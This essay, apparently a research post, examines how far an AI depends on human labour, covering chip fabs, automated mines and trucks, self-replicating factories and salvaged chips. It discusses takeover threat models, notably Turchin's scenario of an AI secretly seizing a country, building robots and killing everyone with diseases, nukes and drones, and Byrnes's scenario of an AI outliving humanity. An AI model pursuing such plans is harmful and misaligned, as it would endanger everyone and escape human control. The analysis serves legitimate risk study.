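Electricity would probably fail first. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC uses nearly 10 percent of Taiwan's power, far too much for backup generators to replace. Even a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can shut down machines and ruin the wafers inside them. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. Samsung had some warning and a full staff, but still needed about six weeks to return production to near-normal levels.

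If the power stayed on, the machines would slowly drift out of adjustment. Software already corrects much of this. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes optical instruments that measure how well each layer lines up with the one below, so that the lithography machine can adjust itself from one wafer to the next. But software can't correct for a worn seal or a failed pump. In etching machines, residue builds up on the chamber walls and eventually flakes onto the wafers, so technicians have to open the chamber and clean it or replace its lining. When measurements go outside their limits, the control system takes the machine out of service. An AI could override this, but the machine would then make defective chips.

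A fab tolerates such stoppages much less well than a data center does. Suppose it has 100 types of machine and five of each, and each machine runs for an average of ten days before it needs a person, with stoppages random and independent. Every wafer needs every type, so the line breaks when the last machine of any one type stops. The chance that the line is still complete after *t* days is:

[1 − (1 − e^(−*t*/10))^5]^100

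On these assumptions, 61 percent of the machines would still be working after five days, but there would be only a 39 percent chance that the fab could still start a wafer and finish it. After a week, the chance would be 4 percent. If the machines ran for an average of 30 days instead, the chance would fall to 39 percent after 15 days, still far short of the three months that a wafer takes, although wafers already close to completion might get through. These numbers are only illustrative. A real fab has many copies of some machines and very few of others, and this unevenness would tend to stop the line sooner.

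Supplies set another limit. Photoresist typically keeps for months if it stays cold, and some cleaning chemicals decompose in storage. Fabs also use large volumes of acids, solvents and gases, many of which drivers deliver by truck. TSMC reports that most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs. This shortens the trip, but people still have to run the chemical plants and connect the tankers. Unfinished wafers would also deteriorate during a long stop, so a fab that restarted would probably have to scrap many of them.

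### One machine and its suppliers

The finest layers of an AI chip require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*). Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each one into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's current standard model prints about 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model.

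The mirrors come from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. According to a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report, ASML warns that it could not carry on its business if Zeiss could not keep up production. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. Zeiss itself needs suppliers, including makers of glass that barely expands when it warms. ASML's machines also contain magnets made with rare-earth metals. China restricted exports of some of these metals in 2025 but has suspended the restrictions until November 2026. ASML reports no material effect on its customers so far.

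ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. ASML and TSMC together employ about 135,000 people, not counting anyone at the suppliers. Not all of these people are essential, but nobody has worked out which ones are.

Ordinary materials have more suppliers. TSMC lists five major suppliers for each of its main categories, which include raw wafers, chemicals and gases, so it might survive the loss of any one supplier. Switching would still take time, because TSMC requires each wafer supplier to pass strict quality tests. An AI could also do without EUV by using older lithography, though the chips would be slower and use more power. The parts of the chain with the fewest suppliers therefore limit production of the best chips more than chip production in general.

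### Restarting the fabs without their workers

It is harder to know whether an AI could restart the fabs with robots in place of their former workers. In his conversation with Cotra, published in Asterisk magazine in June 2026, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs, because much of what Taiwan's engineers know about their machines is tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill that workers learn and pass on through practice. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that other organizations have found this expertise difficult to copy.

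Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, because automating them is profitable. Her second answer is that AI systems might become such good general learners that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not sure that the first answer holds. He argued that if a fab would run no faster without people, replacing them would save only their wages. Those savings look small. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* puts average pay and benefits at about $136,000 per employee. Most technicians probably earn far less, but even at that average, all 24,917 of them would cost about $3.4 billion a year, less than 3 percent of TSMC's revenue of about $122 billion.

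Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. The evidence supports her on this point. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave the industry short of engineers and technicians. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but suspected that the real obstacle might be that tacit knowledge is hard to move to new places. If he is right, capturing that knowledge would be even more valuable, which strengthens Cotra's case about incentives but doesn't show that training an AI on the knowledge would work.

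TSMC is trying to record its employees' know-how. They registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about seven for every current employee. The company is also turning manufacturing experience into standard software procedures, and its remote teams work together through wearable devices, which could in principle record how an expert carries out a repair. Lee's thought experiment leaves out most of this. If the workers vanished, they would leave behind not only the textbooks but also the settings stored in each machine, years of maintenance records and the trade-secret register. An AI with access to all of it would start well ahead of an outsider with a textbook. But a written record may not capture how a correctly seated part feels, and the workers may never have recorded problems they solved by habit.

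The speed of the fab is a problem for Cotra's second answer. According to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, engineers get approval for a change, run experimental wafers and study the results before applying the change to every wafer. Some results appear within hours, but a fault that shows up only in the finished chip can take three months to detect. An AI could test many changes at once and think faster than any engineer between tests, but it could not move wafers through the fab much faster. A problem that took ten full rounds of testing, at three months each, would take two and a half years.

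Companies have already tested part of this dispute by building fabs in new countries. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it told investors that production would slip to 2025 because too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. It said it was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. Wei told investors in January 2025 that its share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan. A Japanese fab run by a TSMC subsidiary also started volume production at the end of 2024. TSMC is now bringing forward the opening of its second Arizona fab, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC runs record profit in 2025, looks to speed up expansion* (2026).

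So the knowledge can move within a few years, at least for a process that already works elsewhere, but in these cases it moved with people. TSMC's list of its managers shows that the heads of the Arizona and Japanese operations both previously ran large fabs in Taiwan. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* summarizes a DigiTimes report, which found that TSMC had already deployed almost all the Taiwanese teams it could spare. The new fabs could also use the same toolmakers and material suppliers as the old ones. This supports Lee's view that the expertise is in people, and it suggests that a restart without them would take longer than three and a half years, though it doesn't show how much longer.

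ASML's work on its old machines comes closer to the situation Lee describes. The company introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all PAS 5500s are still in use. About ten years ago, ASML started a program to keep them running until at least 2035, partly because it was losing knowledge of the machines as experienced engineers retired. Its staff have had to recover documentation, reverse-engineer components and redesign electronics that suppliers no longer make. They have kept the machines working, which suggests that lost knowledge can be recovered. But the work has taken years, even though ASML designed the machine and it is much simpler than an EUV system.

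An estimate of "decades" therefore seems too long for an AI that had trained on fab work beforehand and had capable robots in place, but quite plausible for one that had to start with only records. The delay matters because the AI would depend on its existing chips until it could make new ones. If 10 percent of them failed each year, about 70 percent would still work after three and a half years, the time it took to open the Arizona fab. After 20 years, about 12 percent would.

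## Mines, transport and automated factories

Chip factories depend on mines for raw materials, on trucks to deliver them, and on other factories for parts and tools. Companies already run some of these operations with nobody at the controls. These automated operations still need people for maintenance, loading and anything unexpected, and most of those people have to be on site or within driving distance.

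### A copper mine with driverless trucks

At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, 33 driverless trucks haul rock around an open pit. All 33 had been running since August 2025, according to *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025), by the mine's owner, Freeport-McMoRan. Seven more trucks still had drivers, and the company planned to park those at the end of 2025. By spring 2026 the driverless trucks had moved more than 50 million tons of material.

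The company calls this fully autonomous haulage, but this describes only the driving. Operators still sit in the shovels that load the trucks. In an open-pit mine, crews also drill the rock, fill the holes with explosives and clear the area before each blast. Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad's Autonomous Command Center Comes Online* (2025) describes controllers and dispatchers watching the trucks around the clock from a building at the mine. Technicians work in the pit. In Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026), the superintendent of the driverless fleet says these roles are "critical to keeping the system running."

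The trucks can drive themselves partly because people modified the mine for them. Workers widened the roads, upgraded the data network and closed off a zone for the driverless trucks. They also built two tunnels so that light vehicles could get past that zone, and everyone who drives in the pit has to train for encounters with the trucks, partly on a simulator, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025). A truck should stop by itself when something blocks its way, but a person presumably still has to clear the obstacle.

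By September 2025, 217 drivers had moved to other roles in the company. If the old fleet was about as large as the 40 trucks then running, each truck had needed about five drivers to cover every shift. About 80 of the 217 now operate shovels and other mine equipment, and 15 support the driverless trucks. The company had promised that nobody would lose a job, so the mine may not have needed all of them in their new roles.

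Driverless haulage is spreading quickly. S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 driverless haul trucks in the world's surface mines in May 2023, and MINE, a trade magazine, puts the number at more than 3,800 by 2025. China's fleet grew from 562 to 2,090 in one year, according to Mining Technology. The remaining gaps in automation are often mundane. At the Salobo copper mine in Brazil, some Caterpillar trucks still have drivers because the mine's automation system, made by the rival manufacturer Komatsu, doesn't control them, Krishnan reports. At one of BHP's Australian iron mines, workers were still cleaning the solar panels by hand in 2023. EV Magazine's *The Autonomous Electric Vehicles Inside BHP's Mines* calls BHP's Escondida Norte pit in Chile fully autonomous, but that describes only the pit, and the ore still has to go through the mine's processing plants.

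### A truck route with nobody behind the wheel

Aurora Innovation, an American company, has run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston since spring 2025. By the end of June 2026, its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Aurora designed the system for Level 4 on the auto industry's scale of driving automation (Aurora, 2025). A Level 4 vehicle needs no human to take over, but it drives only in specific areas and under defined conditions. When Aurora announced software that can handle rain, fog and strong wind, it said that bad weather had constrained its driverless trucks in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025.

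Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck manufacturer Paccar, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora said there was no technical or safety problem, and that the observer would only monitor the trip and help if the truck broke down. In July 2026 it launched a second fleet, built on another manufacturer's trucks, with nobody behind the wheel. An employee from its roadside-assistance team still rides in the back on some trips.

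When an Aurora truck meets something unfamiliar, it can signal people in a command center for help. In a test before the launch, a truck came upon a funeral procession with a police motorcyclist directing traffic, and a remote specialist looked at the scene and advised it to proceed. The specialist can only advise, because the truck's own system always keeps control. Transport Topics, which describes the episode, says Aurora's initial goal was one specialist for every ten trucks.

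A remote adviser can't change a tire. If a sensor or computer fails, the truck pulls over, and if it can't continue, someone has to drive out to it. In July 2026 Aurora was still arranging this roadside help with companies that repair ordinary trucks. The trucks also need people between trips. Before the launch, Aurora said it planned to have its trucks weighed, fueled and inspected at a terminal south of Dallas, with a repair shop staffed by technicians from the truck-leasing company Ryder. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says the company had only recently begun supervised tests of fueling at ordinary truck stops. In the same letter, one customer says its own drivers still handle the final stretch of each delivery.

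Some of these tasks can disappear without a robot learning to do them. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. Regulators have exempted driverless trucks that carry warning beacons on the cab, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. A drivers' association and road-safety groups opposed the exemption.

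Aurora's driverless truck fleet is still tiny. It was operating ten trucks in December 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. In late October 2026, Aurora expected to have 200 by the end of the year, with just over 20 built and waiting to join. That looks optimistic, because building 20 trucks a week for the remaining nine weeks would add only about 180, and Aurora did not expect to reach that rate until early December.

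Container ports are more automated because they are closed sites where the same few movements repeat all day. At the most automated terminals, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, and cranes stack them without an operator on board. People in a control room usually step in when a crane can't complete a lift. Workers on the ships still fasten and release most containers by hand. In the United States, the dockworkers' contract limits automation.

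### Factories that run in the dark

Claims about factories without workers are harder to check than claims about trucks. The usual example is FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots. According to press reports from the early 2000s, its robots were building about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Even if this is accurate, a 30-day run at that rate would use parts for 1,500 robots and produce 1,500 finished ones. Either the line had very large storage areas at both ends, or people kept it supplied and only the assembly hall had no workers.

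Another popular example is a Philips factory in the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms assemble electric shavers. When a New York Times reporter visited in 2012, the factory had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China, though online accounts often say the only people there are nine quality inspectors. The factory would still stop without its staff. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that, by its own account, can run around the clock with the lights off, but someone has to refit the line for each new phone model, every year or so.

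Cotra mentions workers in almost fully automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee describes a worker who sets a box of parts next to a robot. He argues that this is often the cheapest arrangement, because a simple robot fixed to the floor costs less and lasts longer than one that can walk over and fetch the box. If so, companies may keep these jobs long after a machine could do them, and an AI could not count on the market to remove them.

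### Quartz from one small town

Some materials come from so few places that their supply depends on a small number of workers. Wafer makers melt silicon in bowls called crucibles, which must be made of extremely pure quartz to avoid contaminating the silicon and which wear out after one or a few uses. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp supply more than 80 percent of the world's high-purity quartz from neighboring operations at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. The 80 percent figure comes from *WE'VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, published by Hunterbrook, which has ties to an investment fund that trades on its reporting.

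Sibelco and The Quartz Corp both stopped work on September 26, 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm cut roads, railways, power and mobile phone service. Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) reported that five days later there was still no date for reopening. The sites had suffered little damage. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that Sibelco's finished stock was intact and that its main need was electricity. Sibelco resumed production and shipments on October 10, two weeks after the shutdown. The Quartz Corp took longer and expected to need some weeks to return to normal.

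The stoppage at Spruce Pine barely affected chip production. *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*, by the mineral market analysts Project Blue, reports that TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and the German chipmaker Infineon all expected no significant disruption because they had enough inventory. The stoppage was too short to show how long those inventories would last, and it doesn't show that the industry could do without Spruce Pine. Project Blue says no other source matches the purity of Spruce Pine's quartz and that even Chinese producers import it.

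The recovery also took a lot of human work. Sibelco says its staff and contractors cleared debris, repaired roads and installed temporary generators for emergency shelters and local businesses. The Quartz Corp had up to a quarter of its workforce helping the community. After a storm like this, an AI without human workers would need machines to clear roads and mend power lines, as well as machines to mine quartz.

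### The last few percent of the work

Lee thinks AI needs people in many scattered places because he expects machines to do 99 percent of many jobs, with a person on the spot for the 1 percent they can't do. His examples include climbing poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

Scattering the remaining work across many sites can increase the number of people needed to do it. Suppose a site employs 200 people and machines take over 99 percent of their work. The remaining work would fill two full-time jobs. But if someone has to be available at every hour, one post takes about five people, as it did for each truck at Bagdad. A site that needs both a mechanic and an electrician on hand takes ten. Across 100,000 such sites, that is between 500,000 and a million people, although the work would fill only 200,000 jobs. Nobody has counted the real sites,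 so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

Spruce Pine suggests that Lee's argument is weaker for some sites than for others. If quarries' customers hold enough stock to wait two weeks, one traveling crew could look after ten quarries by spending one working day at each. A coal plant could not share a crew this way, because its operators have to deal with a critical alarm every few hours. The number of people an AI needs therefore depends on both the number of sites and how long each one can wait for a crew.

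In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organization Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots. He also considers the objection that some tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

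If people still do a share *h* of the work behind each unit of output, the same workforce can support 1/*h* times as much output. The table applies this to an assumed workforce of 20 million, which is roughly in line with Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

| Share of work people still do | People needed at today's output | Output at which all 20 million are busy again |
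|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 million | Today's level |
| 5% | 1 million | 20 times today's |
| 1% | 200,000 | 100 times today's |
| None | None | Labor sets no limit |

Binder's argument about growth and Lee's argument about independence from people can both be right, because an economy in which people do 5 percent of the work can grow enormously and still stop if they leave. Lee expects much the same growth as Binder. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand the whole system.

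Binder and Lee disagree about what happens next. Binder thinks that by the time production had grown 20-fold, people would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. That is a guess about future technology, and his arithmetic isn't evidence for or against it. Lee expects people and robots to go on complementing each other for a long time. The warning triangles are slight evidence for Binder's view, since an awkward task disappeared once regulators accepted a substitute. Salobo is evidence for Lee's, because the obstacle there was incompatible equipment from two manufacturers, which better AI alone would not fix.

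The 20-fold figure also depends on freed workers being able to do the remaining jobs. At Bagdad many could, with training, often at the same mine. A truck driver could not as easily replace a technician who has spent years on one kind of lithography machine. If the remaining work requires a skill that only a few thousand people have, and training can only triple their number, output can only triple, however many drivers are free.

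If an AI still depended on people, growth of this kind would at first make it need more of them. At 5 percent, it would need one million people to maintain today's output and ten million to maintain ten times as much. Its dependence would fall only if it used some of the new industry to automate the tasks people still did.

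## The smallest industrial base that could sustain AI

The chip industry is so large and spread out because companies built it to supply billions of customers cheaply. An AI that only had to keep itself running might manage with far less. Engineers were working on a version of this problem decades before modern AI, because building factories in space requires deciding what to send from Earth. A newer debate is about an AI that starts with two robots and the ruins of the present economy.

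### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory that could land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the surface. Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs to make a floor 120 meters across, then dig up more soil around its edge. Chemical plants would extract metals from the soil with acid, other machines would cast and assemble parts, and a roof of solar cells would supply the power. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough for a second factory.

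Whether such a factory can copy itself depends on closure, the share of its materials, parts and energy that it can produce without outside supply. Materials closure means getting every necessary chemical element from the soil. Parts closure means making every component of every machine, including the machines that make components. The factory also needs enough power, and enough information to control the work. In 1980, the fallback was for people on Earth to operate the factory by radio. An AI could do that job itself, so information is the requirement that AI makes easier to meet.

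Materials looked manageable. If an element makes up a share *O* of the factory and a share *I* of the soil, and the chemical plants recover a fraction *E* of it, each kilogram of new factory requires this many kilograms of soil:

*O* / (*E* × *I*)

The team assumed that a factory could recover 93 percent of each element from lunar soil. The soil is about 13 percent iron, so a factory that was 30 percent iron would need only about 2.4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms. The element that requires the most soil determines the total. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it built, while the team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. An AI on Earth would have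 ores much richer than lunar soil, and scrap metal that people had already refined.

The team found the parts harder to account for. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team thought four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster molds, depositing thin metal films, drawing fibers from molten rock, and cutting with lasers. They did not prove this, because compiling and checking a full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours. Instead they considered a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, springs, shafts and pipes, and left the microelectronics to a separate analysis.

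The electronics equipment accounted for only 3 to 7 tonnes of the seed, but that figure understates the problem, because each machine added to fill a gap may contain parts that the factory can't make either. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the same design, the list of parts to make stays finite only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one kind that is not yet listed. If that average is *m*, a list of *N* kinds grows to *N*/(1 − *m*). Starting from 1,000 kinds, it ends at 2,000 if *m* is 0.5 and at 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. The world economy makes all its own machines, so a finite list must exist. But NASA's team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown," and nobody seems to have settled the question since.

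### Why chips dominate the last few percent

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent, though for factories that did not have to copy themselves. Space engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts." It includes microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all of which would come from Earth. If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass, one tonne of imports supports this many tonnes of new equipment:

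1 / (1 − *c*)

At 90 percent closure, one tonne of imports is enough for 10 tonnes of equipment. At 96 percent it is enough for 25 tonnes, and at 99 percent for 100. An AI that had outlived humanity could no longer import parts and would have to use what people had left in warehouses. With 1,000 tonnes of vitamin parts and 90 percent closure, it could build 10,000 tonnes of equipment before the parts ran out.

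This arithmetic assumes that the warehouse holds the right mix of parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that surplus steel can't replace missing actuators, electronics or measuring instruments. An industry that made 99 percent of its own mass but no chips would stop growing when its stored chips ran out.

Chips are prominent in the remainder because they weigh very little and take an immense amount of equipment to make. The silicon in a large AI processor weighs about 1.5 grams, so a tonne is enough for more than 600,000 processors. An EUV lithography machine weighs at least 150 tonnes, more than NASA's whole seed factory. Space engineers who can import chips therefore have good reason to do so, which is why *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" to achieve than full closure.

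Most later designs take the same approach. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a probe that brings its electronics and solar cells from Earth. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) makes simple machines and imports most of the complicated ones. On Mars or an asteroid, it would also need a human crew that grew with it. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) avoids most electronics by giving its robots mechanical controls based on 18th- and 19th-century techniques. Asteroid rock would supply 95 to 99 percent of each robot, but the spacecraft would need to bring enough vitamin parts for 3,000 of them.

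Full closure therefore seems to require simple machines. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Ellery, 2016) argues that a self-replicating factory needs nearly 100 percent closure, including all the tools that make its parts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes that this requirement favors common minerals and simple designs over sophisticated ones. NASA's design had both computers and laser cutters, but according to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022), a robot that needs microprocessors, or a 3D printer that needs a high-energy laser, is enormously hard to reproduce from local materials.

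An AI could simplify its mines and trucks, but it would still need powerful computers to run on. NASA's team estimated that its lunar seed factory would have needed about 34 gigabytes of computer memory, less than a single modern AI chip has. An industrial base for AI has to produce much more powerful computers than that factory needed, which is a harder problem than the one the team studied.

### Two robots and the remains of a city

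Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an AI would need a chip industry at the start. In his thought experiment, everyone on Earth dies at once. One AI survives, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with its own solar panel and controlling two robots remotely. Each extra chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can build more robots from scrap. Byrnes accepts that restarting chip production would take a long time, but he expects the AI to succeed because it would have all the time it needed.

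Byrnes was replying to a commenter who had claimed that such robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern supply chains. He argued that solar panels can work for 30 years, and that GPUs can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain decent GPUs, and he thinks data centers hold hundreds of millions more. If one robot broke, he argued, another could repair it. He also pointed out that students had built crude robots without fingers for about $20,000, and that these could already vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

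The commenter was the same skeptic who dropped his objection about power because the AI had its own solar supply. He then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, slowly and painfully. Byrnes was right about weeks and months, since even AI Impacts measures a GPU's life in years.

The commenter also raised an objection that solar panels don't answer. He thought an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and fewer accessible resources. The argument about resources is weak, since a dead city contains more refined steel, copper and aluminum than a small group of robots could use. Limited computing power is a more serious problem because fewer copies of the AI could work on rebuilding. His figure is only a guess, but the timescale matters because the AI would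 have to make new chips before it ran out of old ones.

### How long salvage could last

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the AI can reach *S* working chips, loses a fraction *f* of the remaining ones each year and needs at least *W* to carry on. Its time limit in years is:

ln(*S*/*W*) / *f*

If the AI started with 100 million chips, needed at least 10,000, and lost 10 percent a year, the rate used earlier for data centers, it could run for about 92 years. Ten times as many chips would add only 23 years, while halving the failure rate would double the time to 184 years, so the chips' lifetime matters more than their number. Chips in storage probably last longer than chips in use, though an abandoned building eventually lets in water, which ruins electronics. At either failure rate, salvaged chips would last decades longer than needed if rebuilding took 50 years, but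 would run out too soon if it took 300.

Some other parts would run out sooner. Lithium batteries lose capacity even in storage, and most would probably be useless within 20 years. The AI could instead power robots through cables during the day. Motors and bearings wear out too, but cars and household appliances would provide an enormous supply of replacements.

An AI would be in the most danger at the start, when one accident could end its effort to sustain itself. Suppose it has two robots, and each has a 10 percent chance per month of a breakdown that only the other can fix. The chance that both are broken at once at some point in the first year is about 2 percent if repairs take three days, and about 17 percent if they take a month. Others in the debate raised the same worry, and one concluded that an AI would be vulnerable to accidents until it had built some spare robots. People could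 test today how quickly robots can repair each other.

Byrnes's case also depends on how much computing a robot needs. He expects a future AI might need no more than about one chip to match a person. Some people think each robot will always need around 10,000 good GPUs. If they are right, two robots would need 20,000 GPUs and about 25 megawatts of electricity, which no rooftop could provide, and 100 million salvaged chips would run only 10,000 robots.

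### Whether simpler chips would do

Salvaged chips can keep an AI running for decades, but the supply will eventually run out. Byrnes thinks a minimal chip supply chain could be much simpler than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws the circuit pattern on the wafer with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer details than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and he considers the machines far easier to build. But they are extremely slow, so he imagines an AI filling huge warehouses with millions of them.

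An AI that only had to replace its losses would need far fewer lithography machines than one trying to grow. Suppose one machine takes 25 days to draw one layer on one wafer, and each chip has 20 layers fine enough to need it. A thousand machines would finish 730 wafers a year. At 20 working processors per wafer, they would make 14,600 processors, enough to replace annual losses of 10 percent in a stock of 146,000. These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that slow lithography is a much bigger obstacle to growth than to survival.

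Lithography is only one part of chipmaking, though. The AI would also need pure silicon, photoresist, vacuum pumps, etching machines and instruments that measure tiny defects, and it would have to learn to make all of them. Even ASML has needed years to recover lost knowledge of one of its own old machines.

Older kinds of chips would be easier to make but would use far more electricity for the same work. Intel's Pentium III had about 28 million transistors in 1999, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. Matching the transistor count of one H100 would take nearly 3,000 Pentium IIIs, which would draw nearly 60 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100, and would still be slower. An AI that could run on a few H100s might accept this and build a field of solar panels, but one that wanted millions of copies of itself could not. The chip factories of 1999 were much simpler than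 today's, but they still needed hundreds of steps and many suppliers.

### Turchin's robotic country

Byrnes's scenario begins after everyone has died, while Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risks, asked what an AI would have to build before killing everyone. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023), he argues that an AI without robots could still kill everyone, if it didn't need to survive, or rule by enslaving people. To rule a world without people, it would need robotic industry that ran without human help. Nanotechnology (tiny machines that build things atom by atom) would be the quickest way to get this, but Turchin thinks ordinary robots would be enough.

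In Turchin's scenario, a moderately capable AI secretly takes over one country and rules it through human puppets. It builds robots there that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people. It then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. He says that chip factories are the main difficulty and that the build-up might take about a year.

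A year looks too short to build such a base. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, even with experienced staff and access to suppliers worldwide. An AI that controlled one country through a puppet government would also need imports, because no country today makes all the machines and materials for advanced chips. The government could import them while the takeover remained secret, but the imports would end once the attack began. The AI would then depend on its stockpile until its own factories could make everything.

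Turchin also asks for more industry than survival requires. He wants a robotic economy about the size of the world economy, with enough hidden data centers to survive retaliation, and he admits that hiding it could be difficult. A smaller base would be easier to hide but also easier to destroy, so its size would depend on how much resistance the AI expected as well as on what its machines needed.

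### A base for survival and a base for growth

An AI that only maintains itself needs much the same kinds of equipment as one that also expands. Freitas and Zachary distinguish a factory's ability to make every kind of part from its ability to make enough of them fast enough. To survive indefinitely, an AI must be able to make everything that wears out as fast as it wears out, and to grow, it must make those things faster.

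One participant in the takeover debate guessed that an AI would need, at a minimum, a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. That might be enough to start with, but without chip production it would eventually run down. A fuller list looks like this:

| What the base must contain | To survive indefinitely | To grow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Enough working chips for the AI and its robots, plus spares to last until it can make more | More chips every year |
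| Power | A supply that works without the public grid, and a way to replace panels, inverters and batteries | New power supply for every new factory |
| Robots | Enough that one accident can't stop repairs, and a workshop that can make every part that wears out | A factory that builds robots faster than they wear out |
| Materials | Mostly scrap, plus pure silicon and industrial chemicals | Mines, refineries and transport once scrap runs short |
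| Tools | A way to make every machine tool, pump and measuring instrument on which the base relies | Many copies of each |
| Chip production | A small, slow factory, perhaps for older designs | Fast factories, and others that make their equipment |
| Knowledge | Practical skill in all of these trades | The ability to design and build new plants |

The AI would not need all of this on the first day. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers an AI that builds its industry in space, describes dependence on human-controlled resources as declining in stages as closure rises. On Earth, the order in which the AI needed each industry would depend on how quickly existing equipment wore out. Robot repair would have to work within weeks and battery production within perhaps 20 years, while solar panel production could wait 30. A chip factory might also be able to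 wait decades, provided the AI had enough spare chips and each robot needed few of them.

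## People working under AI direction

An AI without robots can still get physical work done by hiring people. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) recruited staff, set their shifts and told them what to do. The agents made many mistakes, which the staff often had to correct. But an AI trying to hold power would also have to keep a very large number of people working for it, which would be a bigger problem than poor management.

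### Two businesses with AI managers

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, and it watches the shop through security cameras, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

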